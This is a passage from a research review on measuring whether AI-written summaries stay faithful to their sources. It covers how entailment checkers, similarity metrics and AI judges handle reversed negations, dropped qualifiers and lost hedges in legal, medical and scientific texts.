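The two-way score is the lower of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. This helps because many of LexFlip's edits break entailment in only one direction. If a policy covers all passengers, it covers some of them, and in ordinary logic a driver who must report an accident may report it. Together, the changes from "all" to "some" and from "must" to "may" account for 124 pairs, a third of the set.

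The one-way margin of 0.424 is more relevant to summaries, which omit too much to entail their sources. A one-way checker that accepts "some passengers" is correct under the definition of faithfulness, even though the difference would matter to a passenger without cover. LexFlip therefore mixes contradictions with claims that are only weaker than the original, so a low one-way margin isn't always a defect.

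The entailment model would have failed the usual check on identical pairs. It gave a sentence and its exact copy an average entailment probability of 0.78, and reached 99% on only 1.3% of these pairs. Baral concludes that nobody should discard a metric for failing that check. This is reasonable, but a model that scores exact copies this low might also reject many harmless rewordings. Baral acknowledges that LexFlip has no harmless rewordings to test this. The edits also resemble the contrasts in entailment training data, such as negations and opposites, so the model may be picking up on familiar patterns. The result covers only single sentences, so it doesn't show how well entailment checkers perform on long documents.

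No type of edit produced a large reaction across all 13 scorers. Dropped negations had the highest average margin, at 0.333, followed by reversed time order at 0.272 and multiplied amounts at 0.256. Changing "all" to "some" averaged 0.153, swapping "and" and "or" 0.069, and swapping the insured and the insurer just 0.035. Nine of the 13 scorers barely react to any edit, which lowers all these averages, and the party swap rests on only 14 pairs. Still, saying that the wrong party must pay is a serious error, and a summary that does so should not score as nearly perfect. The weak reaction to amounts fits *FinNuE* (2025), a test on financial sentences in which BERTScore failed to rank the closest number above the farthest in 8% to 17% of cases.

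### The judge's scoring rules

The AI judge, DeepSeek's chat model, scored each pair five times on a ten-point scale, taking off one point for each legal error. It was not told which kind of pair it was scoring. Exact copies averaged 10.00, edited sentences 6.69 and unrelated sentences 1.06. Because exact copies averaged 10.00, nearly all of the 14% of pairs that the judge failed to rank correctly must have involved edited sentences that also got full marks.

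The average score was 4.72 when "may" replaced "must", but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may". Baral interprets this to mean that the judge responds to how serious a change seems, not to whether the two sentences have the same legal effect. A faithfulness checker should, if anything, show the opposite pattern, because "must" implies "may" but not the reverse. Changing "may" to "must" adds an obligation that the source doesn't support, and someone who believes it could lose money or a right.

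Much of the judge's leniency came from its instructions. With the same model, the margin was 0.421 under a detailed prompt that followed the human raters' rules and 0.687 under a short prompt without the list of error types. Repeating the test with the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002. Under the detailed prompt, a reversal counts as one error and lowers the score by one point, however much harm it might do. Baral tested only one judge model and does not explain why the detailed prompt's margin was 0.421 here but 0.370 in the main test. But with the short prompt, the judge scored slightly higher than two-way entailment, so LexFlip does not establish that entailment models catch reversals better than AI judges do.

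### Length as a predictor of legal ratings

LexFlip's edits omit nothing substantial except the negation in 21 pairs. Baral also compared metrics with human ratings of real simplifications, using FrJUDGE, which Beauchemin and colleagues built from Quebec home and car insurance forms. GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 clauses, and five law students rated how well each result kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

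The students first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then started at the top of that band and took off one point for each error. Errors included invented facts, contradictions, inconsistent terms and omissions of essential facts, such as the maximum amount of cover.

The five students' ratings varied widely. Two students gave the same score only 26% of the time. Three of the five averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. On average, one student's ratings correlated at 0.597 with the mean of the other four.

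A measure that only compares the lengths of the two texts did better than that. Baral found a correlation of 0.641 between the difference in length and the students' average rating, with smaller differences predicting higher ratings. The best of the embedding, BERTScore and entailment metrics reached 0.482, and two-way entailment reached 0.395. Only the AI judge beat length, at 0.755. An average of five people's ratings is easier to predict than any one person's, so this doesn't show that length is a better judge than a law student. But metrics designed to compare meanings should still beat a measure that ignores meaning.

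According to Baral, this is because the ratings mostly reflect whether anything was left out. Omission was the most common error, each error lowered the rating by a point, and a clause that loses a condition usually gets shorter. The same length measure had the lowest margin on LexFlip, 0.011, because "must" and "may" are nearly the same length. A developer who chose a metric by its correlation with these ratings could therefore pick one that barely detects reversals, which is one argument for scoring omissions and reversals separately. Across the 13 scorers, the rank correlation between the two results was 0.24, but the uncertainty range, −0.39 to 0.75, is too wide to show whether scorers that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

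Length is a poor measure of omissions too, because it doesn't show which fact is missing. In the discharge letter, "She should not take ibuprofen" has five words and "Her temperature was normal by the third day" has eight, so a length measure would penalise a summary more for omitting the temperature than for omitting the warning.

### Attempts to repair similarity metrics

Training can make a similarity metric react to negation, but usually with some drawbacks. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. These pairs and some human-rated translations were used to train NegBLEURT, a version of the learned metric BLEURT that is meant to score a negated sentence near 0 and a paraphrase near 1.

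On a set of deliberately damaged translations, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to a missing noun was slightly lower than BLEURT-20's, at 0.10 against 0.14, so learning to catch reversals did not give it a general ability to catch omissions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that training, because Anschütz and colleagues started from a much smaller version of BLEURT.

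*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) added uncertain statements to the training. The starting model rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training on negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, the similarity to the "hoax" sentence fell to 0.39 and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85. On a search test built around negation, the share of correct rankings rose from 8% to 41%, where guessing gives 25%. But the model's average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

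*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev et al., 2026) explains why this trade-off may be hard to avoid. An embedding model represents a whole sentence as one vector, and search works best when texts on the same topic have similar vectors. A sentence and its negation are on the same topic, so pushing their vectors apart works against this. Training four models to separate such pairs reduced search performance by 8% to 9% in three of them and by 40% in the fourth, and only partly improved the separation.

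They had more success comparing the sentences token by token, which produces a grid of similarities between every token in one sentence and every token in the other. Keeping only the best match for each token, as BERTScore does, still made altered sentences look almost identical to the originals. A small neural network trained on the whole grid reliably distinguished altered sentences from originals, at least for the kinds of edit in its training data. The grid evidently contains enough information to detect many reversals, but BERTScore's matching and averaging discard it.

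The model from *Focus On Facts* shows how such a repair can go wrong for summaries. Its training set paired each source text with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy containing one false fact. After training, the model scored the faithful version higher in 29.4% of cases, up from 0.4%, but it still scored the false one higher about seven times in ten. Its correlation with experts' consistency ratings on news summaries was already weak, and it fell from 0.206 to 0.020.

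One of those summaries combined real names from an article about Liverpool football club with false claims about a player and drug use. Experts gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency, yet training raised its similarity to the article from 0.41 to 0.89. The experts rated another summary, about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto, fully consistent, but it left out some of the article's details, and training lowered its similarity from 0.91 to 0.45. Every faithful rewrite in the training set kept every fact in its source, so the model learned to treat any missing fact as a difference in meaning.

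## Entailment checkers and AI judges tested on negated sentences

An entailment model that reacts strongly to LexFlip's reversed clauses might also reject a correct sentence just because it contains "not". Suppose a discharge letter says that the patient should not take ibuprofen and that her temperature was normal by the third day. A checker misses a reversal if it accepts "She should take ibuprofen", and raises a false alarm if it rejects "Her temperature was not raised by the third day".

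A checker could catch every reversed statement by rejecting every sentence, but it would also reject the accurate ones. Accepting every sentence would avoid these false alarms but miss every reversal. A test therefore has to count both kinds of error, and most tests of negation count only one.

### Rewordings that should not change the score

To check for false alarms, Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 rewrite summaries of short documents in ways that should have kept their meaning. A good metric should score both versions about the same. One rewrite changed "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". Rewrites like this often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and from UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary. Scores from a judge built on GPT-4o mini changed less.

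Most of the metrics also gave higher scores to summaries with filler. Adding the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" raised scores from the entailment-based and specially trained metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The GPT judge's scores hardly changed, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. It could make the same mistake with a letter that forbids a common treatment.

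Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the experiment with long sources: science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. GPT-4o edited 711 human-written summaries in seven ways. It paraphrased, simplified or shortened them, swapped in synonyms, reduced their vocabulary, added an unrelated sentence from the source, or introduced negations that were supposed to be logically equivalent to the original wording.

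The table shows the average scores before and after the negation edit. SummaC appears twice because it has two versions, one that averages its sentence scores and one that combines them with a trained layer. BARTScore estimates how probable the summary's wording is, given the source.

| Metric | Court judgments | Computer science | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
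| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.73 → 0.32 | 0.68 → 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| SummaC (averaged) | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| SummaC (trained) | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

Negation lowered MiniCheck and UniEval scores by 41% to 56%, while no other edit moved either average by more than 0.07. AlignScore's drop on the court judgments has less to do with negation, since paraphrasing also lowered its score to 0.38. On the other two datasets, AlignScore scores were only about 0.2 even for the original summaries, so they had little room to fall.

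Many of the negated summaries no longer meant the same thing as the originals, so some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. In the example that Mujahid and colleagues print, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite says that they do not. An entailment model flagged between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers say this shows that the negations were inserted as intended, and that a sentence-by-sentence check can misjudge a rewrite whose meaning is spread over several sentences. Such misjudgments may explain some of the flags, but they don't explain the reversed claim about neural networks.

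In the court summaries, the entailment model flagged 56% of the sentences, and the MiniCheck and UniEval scores each fell by 52%. If the flagged sentences really were reversed, those drops were correct, and the trained version of SummaC, whose scores barely changed on two of the datasets, would be missing reversals. Someone would have to check the rewrites by hand to find out whether the experiment measured false alarms or missed reversals. The short-document study is better evidence of false alarms, at least where its rewrites resemble the one about the ACT test.

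### One added "not"

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) measured both failures in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*. To build their dataset, NegHalu, they took true and false statements from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o add a single "not" to each, which made the true statements false and the false ones true. Three further runs of GPT-4o checked the results, and the researchers kept only the examples that passed every check. They then read all 1,950 remaining examples and revised 29.

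Four small open models judged whether each statement was sound, with the relevant source text in the prompt for most tasks. The table gives their accuracy before and after the extra "not" was added. It leaves out 288 examples based on research papers, on which every model also did worse. Half of the statements in the categories shown were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Answers to questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Biographies |
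|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% → 50% | 62% → 50% | 48% → 46% | 62% → 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 55% | 78% → 45% | 66% → 52% | 68% → 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% → 52% | 71% → 51% | 60% → 51% | 65% → 49% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% → 28% | 74% → 52% | 56% → 47% | 59% → 50% |

After negation, most of these results are close to guessing. But the models were not guessing. Seo and colleagues also report how many false statements each model caught and how many true ones it accepted, for the 1,200 examples in the first three columns. These are the counts after negation:

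| Model | False statements caught (of 600) | True statements accepted (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 504 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 422 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B | 578 | 39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 467 | 37 |

Before negation, Llama 3 caught 398 false statements and accepted 443 true ones. Adding "not" made it slightly better at catching false statements and much worse at accepting true ones. Mistral rejected almost every statement. The main failure in NegHalu is rejecting true statements, which a score near 50% doesn't show.

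Some of these alarms may be reasonable. Many of the true negated statements were made by negating false claims. For example, a summary of the discharge letter might wrongly say "Doctors treated her with amoxicillin", which would become "Doctors did not treat her with amoxicillin". That is probably true, because she is allergic to penicillin and amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. But the letter names only the drug she did receive, so a strict checker could mark the negated statement as unsupported.

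NegHalu also tests only errors that add a "not". The ibuprofen error removes one, which leaves an ordinary affirmative sentence. These models tend to flag negated text as wrong, so their high catch rates may not carry over to errors that remove a "not".

When the prompt included two worked examples, asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen3's accuracy on the 1,200 negated statements from 42% to 53% but left Llama 3's at 51%.

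### Newer judges

Nobody seems to have repeated NegHalu on models released in 2026, so its results describe small models that are now well behind the best. Even among small models, results depend a lot on the task. In the experiment with sentences like "John did not visit PlaceA", Doan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect when given one statement and one claim about the same event, including at accepting a negated claim that matched a negated statement, where NegHalu's models failed most. An inability to process "not" therefore cannot fully explain the false alarms.

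Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran the closest test of more recent judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They altered one key fact in a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the altered text, and then had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash check the answers against the original passages. When an answer adopted the false claim, the judges flagged it 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 67% when the answer contained both the false claim and the true one. A summary that states a warning correctly in one place and reverses it in another may therefore be harder to catch than one that only reverses it.

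The judges raised few false alarms. In 42 verdicts on answers that kept to the original fact, they flagged none. People also reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted error. They found no clear false alarms, because most of those answers contained some other mistake. These results are much better than NegHalu's, but they combine all kinds of altered facts, including names, dates and numbers, so they do not show how often the judges catch a dropped "not" or a "must" changed to "may". They also provide little evidence on omissions, which judges often overlook in clinical notes.

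In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on a larger benchmark, built from about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected errors in factual passages with about 84% accuracy, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The benchmark sorts these errors into wrong attributions, wrong numbers and invented details. Because it has no category for reversals, a model could do well on it and still be poor at detecting them.

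Some evidence suggests that judges treat a reversal as serious once they detect it. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied two small models trained to rate summaries from 1 to 5. Changes involving negations and opposites typically lowered one judge's rating to 2 and the other's to 1, as low as for any other kind of error the researchers tested. But the study analysed only pairs in which the rating had changed, so it does not show how often a judge missed a reversal.

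The wording of the judge's question also matters. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, has AI judges check whether a picture meets a list of requirements. Phrasing some of the requirements negatively lowered agreement with the correct answers by 7.8 to 18.8 points for six judges trained to follow instructions. The benchmark also tested each requirement in positive and negative forms, so the answer should always have switched between "yes" and "no". One judge's answers switched 77.5% of the time, and another's switched 40.7% of the time.

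The benchmark avoids the problem by recording separately whether an item should be present or absent. A summary checker could do something similar by answering "Does the letter recommend ibuprofen?" once from the letter and once from the summary, then comparing the answers. None of these studies tested that on summaries.

### How the scoring hides a reversed sentence

Even a checker that recognises a reversal may barely lower the score of the whole summary. Many metrics cannot process a long source at once, so Mujahid and colleagues first retrieve the $K$ source passages most similar to each summary sentence. Let $s_j$ be the $j$-th of $m$ summary sentences, $d_{j,k}$ the $k$-th passage retrieved for it, and $M$ the metric. The score is

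$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\max_{1 \le k \le K} M(s_j, d_{j,k})$$

Like SummaC, the formula keeps only the best match for each sentence and averages the results. MiniCheck was an exception in the experiment because it can process a whole long document, but its sentence scores are still averaged.

As an invented illustration, suppose a ten-sentence summary of a patient's full hospital record has nine correct sentences, each scoring 0.90. The tenth says "She should take ibuprofen", and the metric compares it with three passages:

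| Passage in the record | Score |
|---|---|
| She should not take ibuprofen. | 0.02 |
| She should take paracetamol for pain. | 0.40 |
| Before admission she took ibuprofen for her knee. | 0.55 |

The metric detects the contradiction in the first passage, but the formula discards that result and keeps 0.55:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.90 + 0.55}{10} = 0.865$$

If the tenth sentence were correct and also scored 0.90, the summary would score 0.90, so the reversal lowers the summary's score by 0.035. Without the two misleading passages, the tenth sentence would score 0.02 and the summary 0.812, which still looks like a good score even though the summary recommends a dangerous drug.

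An error is even harder to detect in a longer summary, because one sentence out of $m$ can lower the average score by at most $1/m$. The computer science summaries in the long-document study average 43 sentences, and in a summary of that length a single reversal could lower the score by at most about 0.023.

A developer who sees a score drop by 0.035 has no reason to suspect a reversal, because harmless choices can move the score by far more. Paraphrasing the court summaries lowered AlignScore by 0.14. Retrieving two extra sentences on either side of each match raised it from 0.36 to 0.64, with no change to the summaries.

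Reporting the lowest sentence score would expose the error, but a single false alarm would also give a correct summary a low score. If a checker wrongly flags one correct sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of flagging at least one sentence in a fully correct ten-sentence summary. Models that tend to flag negated sentences wrongly would do even worse on a letter full of warnings. A better option might be to keep both the strongest contradiction and the best match for each sentence, so that a person can compare the two passages.

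### Retrieving passages that say the opposite

The best-match rule is most harmful when the source contradicts itself. For example, a hospital record might contain an admission note that recommends ibuprofen and a later letter that forbids it. A summary that recommends ibuprofen would match the admission note perfectly, even though that advice is out of date.

The retrieval step is unlikely to distinguish a passage from its opposite, because both are about the same topic. *Coverage Under Contradiction* tests this with 63,372 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for one passage, which a language model rewrote to support the opposite claim. For instance, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated.

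On the smallest edits, the two embedding-based search tools scored the original higher in only 58% and 56% of pairs. BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did so in 84%.

This does not mean BM25 handles negation. The queries name a topic rather than a side, so neither version is the right answer, and BM25 may rank the original higher only because the rewrite removed a query word. The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, the other in 58%.

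The embedding tools' near-random choice is the more useful result for a summary checker. If the checker retrieves several passages, it will often get both versions, and the best-match rule will select whichever agrees with the summary. If it retrieves only one, the verdict may depend on which version ranked higher.

### Human labels that forgive a bad sentence

Developers usually validate a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. Most faithfulness benchmarks give each summary one rating, and in principle a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* presents evidence that people apply this rule inconsistently.

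Five open models judged every sentence in four benchmarks. The researchers combined each model's verdicts by taking either the lowest or the average, and compared both results with the human label. If people had followed the strict rule, the lowest verdict should have predicted their labels better. Instead, the average did better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on one benchmark was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest.

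Unreliable judges could produce the same pattern, since one mistaken flag can reduce the lowest verdict to zero. To rule this out, the researchers calculated how many mistakes the models could make without invalidating the comparison, then tested them on hand-labelled sentences. All five models stayed within the limit. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that every model had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

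The study gives better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. All five models found an error in 2% to 40% of the supposedly faithful summaries, depending on the benchmark. In the benchmark with the 40% figure, more than half of the units in a hand-labelled sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. In another, many of the errors were bits of website text left in the summaries, which a rater might sensibly ignore. Overlooking a reversed warning is harder to excuse, but the study does not report how often raters did so.

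Raters also mark correct statements as errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 people to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels, and only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a detail as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source, much as a checker does when its retrieval step fails.

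Labels like these can make a weak metric look good. On a separate set of hotel descriptions, where the researchers had excluded raters who failed an attention check, simple word overlap with the source correlated at 0.63 with the share of raters who saw an error, compared with 0.67 for the best entailment model. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend word overlap as a lightweight option when nothing better is available, but warn that negation can easily make its scores misleading. A hotel that chose its metric by those two correlations would have little reason to prefer the entailment model, even if the hotel's summaries sometimes turned "pets are not allowed" into "pets are allowed".

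## Scientific summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A summary can also mislead by dropping a qualifier, even if it leaves every "not" unchanged. If a hotel allows pets only in its garden rooms, the summary "pets are allowed" could mislead a guest with a dog who is booking a room on the third floor. Scientific papers contain many qualifiers, because a trial tests a particular dose, in a particular group of patients, for a limited time.

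Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether AI summaries keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the newest in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered 100 full articles on clinical studies.

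Two coders labelled a text "generalised" if it stated the results as a generic, in the present tense, or as a recommendation. A generic describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", as in "parental warmth is protective". The table gives a shortened example of each change.

| Change | Abstract | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to generic | Aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin within 90 days of joint surgery. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin. |
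| Past to present | Caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more premature heartbeats. | It does not significantly increase them. |
| Description to recommendation | The results support a Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease. | Patients with heart disease should consider the diet. |

A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two coders (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

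### Rates by model and prompt

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The next table shows the share of summaries of those abstracts that were generalised, first after a simple request and then after a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
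| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, and raised them for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

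They also conclude that newer models tend to do worse. This holds for the Llama models, and Claude's rate doubled between version 2 and version 3.7. But when given a simple request, four of the six newer models had lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo. They advise using Claude for scientific summaries, but this advice is less well supported than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

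For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared AI summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. This figure combines very different models, with a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison included no Claude model. Odds ratios also exaggerate differences between common events, so the figure doesn't mean that AI summaries generalised five times as often. On the medical abstracts, for example, Llama 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39, but 89% of its summaries generalised, about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%.

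These rates depend heavily on verb tense. In the counts reported for the four older models, the number of summaries that generalised a restricted abstract equalled the number that changed past tense to present in all eight combinations of model and prompt. One published example changes little else. The abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer cancers in that group.

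Other summaries left out far more. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were taking certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the abstract doesn't mention safety.

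### When a qualifier can safely go

Whether a sentence stays true without its qualifier depends on the words around it. Linguists study this as monotonicity, which concerns how replacing a term with a more general or more specific one affects a sentence. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) gives the example "Some dogs bark", which implies that some animals bark. But "No dogs bark" does not imply that no animals bark. Dropping a qualifier also makes a term more general, since "patients" covers more people than "patients over 65".

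| Source | Without the qualifier | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients over 65 had side effects. | Some patients had side effects. | Yes |
| All patients over 65 need a kidney test. | All patients need a kidney test. | No |
| She should stop apixaban if she bleeds. | She should stop apixaban. | No, and it reverses the advice on every day she does not bleed. |

"Unless" and "only if" behave like "all" here. For example, "You may take this drug only if your kidneys are healthy" does not support "You may take this drug". Whether a qualifier can be dropped also depends on what it modifies. "All patients improved within 26 weeks" does entail "All patients improved", because the time limit applies to the improvement, not the group. A claim about "most" of a group may not hold for a broader or narrower group.

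A checker cannot rely on a short list of dangerous words. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), a study of how people label entailment, quotes an earlier finding that constructions where generalising is unsafe are "surprisingly widespread". They include superlatives and the condition in an "if" sentence, and semanticists still disagree about how to classify "only".

Generics, which are statements about a group that don't specify how many of its members they cover, make the problem worse. Suppose a trial found that a drug cut deaths in men over 65. It arguably follows that the drug cut deaths in some people, so an entailment checker that interprets the summary "The drug cuts deaths" as a claim about some people can accept it. Many readers will take it to mean nearly everyone. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, cite an earlier experiment in which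 students took generics to cover almost all members of a category.

The wording does little to help a checker detect a missing limit, because the shorter sentence describes the same event in the same terms. The legal edits from "all" to "some" weakened a claim, but dropping a limit on who benefits from a drug usually strengthens it, so a good checker should reject the shorter sentence.

Splitting a text into small facts can separate a claim from its limits, and some fact-checking methods try to keep them together. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim until the missing conditions are taken into account. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the fact they limit and evaluates them together, so "effective over 26 weeks" would not be split into "effective" and a separate fact about duration.

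### Between an omission and a false claim

The dropped "unless" in the discharge letter was both an omission and an unsupported claim, but not every lost qualifier is both. Omitting "over 65" from the sentence about side effects, for example, loses information without adding an error. If the advice on apixaban omits "if she bleeds", the patient may stop a drug she needs, which can do as much harm as dropping a "not".

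*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes checklists for AI judges with two questions about this problem. The first is whether a summary keeps conditions and exceptions, so that no claim becomes unconditional. The second is whether the summary omits anything whose absence makes a stated claim misleading, such as the condition on which a decision depended. This is narrower than a general search for omissions, because the judge can start from a sentence in the summary and look for its limits in the source.

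However, strict wording can also cause consistent summaries to be rejected. One checklist originally allowed claims that were "a reasonable reading" of a conversation. After a revision required claims to be "clearly implied" by the conversation, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78% to 55%.

### Hedges that disappear

Some qualifiers limit how certain a claim is instead of whom it covers. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, but a small model's paraphrase called it the cause. Summaries of clinical notes can also turn uncertain statements into certain ones.

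GPT-5.4 mini compared each rewrite with its source, with neither labeled, and picked the one that expressed more certainty. People agree only weakly on such comparisons, but the model's choices matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did.

When models rewrote the findings as news, they often changed the level of certainty. The table shows results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

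| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Journalists changed the certainty of the findings in only 24% of cases, even though newspaper writing encourages confident language. The comparison with AI rewrites is rough, since the journalists were writing full articles with other aims. The bias is also not always towards overconfidence, as GPT-5.4's results show.

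Belem and colleagues' tests on longer texts are closer to summarisation. Five smaller models summarised, paraphrased or simplified 500 academic abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims that could be matched changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they have not fully validated their method for matching claims.

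Repeated paraphrasing can add to the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average looked right even though many individual sentences were still wrong.

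The two studies reached different results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more confident. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature may reduce overgeneralisation and still make claims sound more certain.

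A faithful summary can still be overconfident if its source is. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after large language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. AI-assisted writing may have removed the hedges, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Newer models and longer reports

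The closest tests of the newest models involve research reports that draw on many papers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited sources justify. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the sources for support and another searched for limits and contradictions. A judge then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no problem) to 5.

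On the largest of the four benchmarks, the share of conclusions with a material problem (a score of 3 or more) was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful family in the 2025 study, but here its models overstated about twice as many conclusions as OpenAI's. The two studies used different tasks, so this does not show that Claude has become worse at summarising a single abstract, but it does make the 2025 advice about which model to use a poor guide to current models.

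One example shows why a yes-or-no check misses such claims. A report concluded that one approach to generating images looked more promising than another. In a test from a paper it cited, people preferred the first approach, but a table in the same paper showed that approach scoring lower on an automatic benchmark. A checker that keeps only the best-matching passage would find the human test and accept the conclusion.

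Models can often recognise an overstatement if they check it separately. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked GPT-6 Astra and other recent models whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. On questions taken from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper had answered the question or nearly done so, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models later checked the papers, they rejected 31 of the 34.

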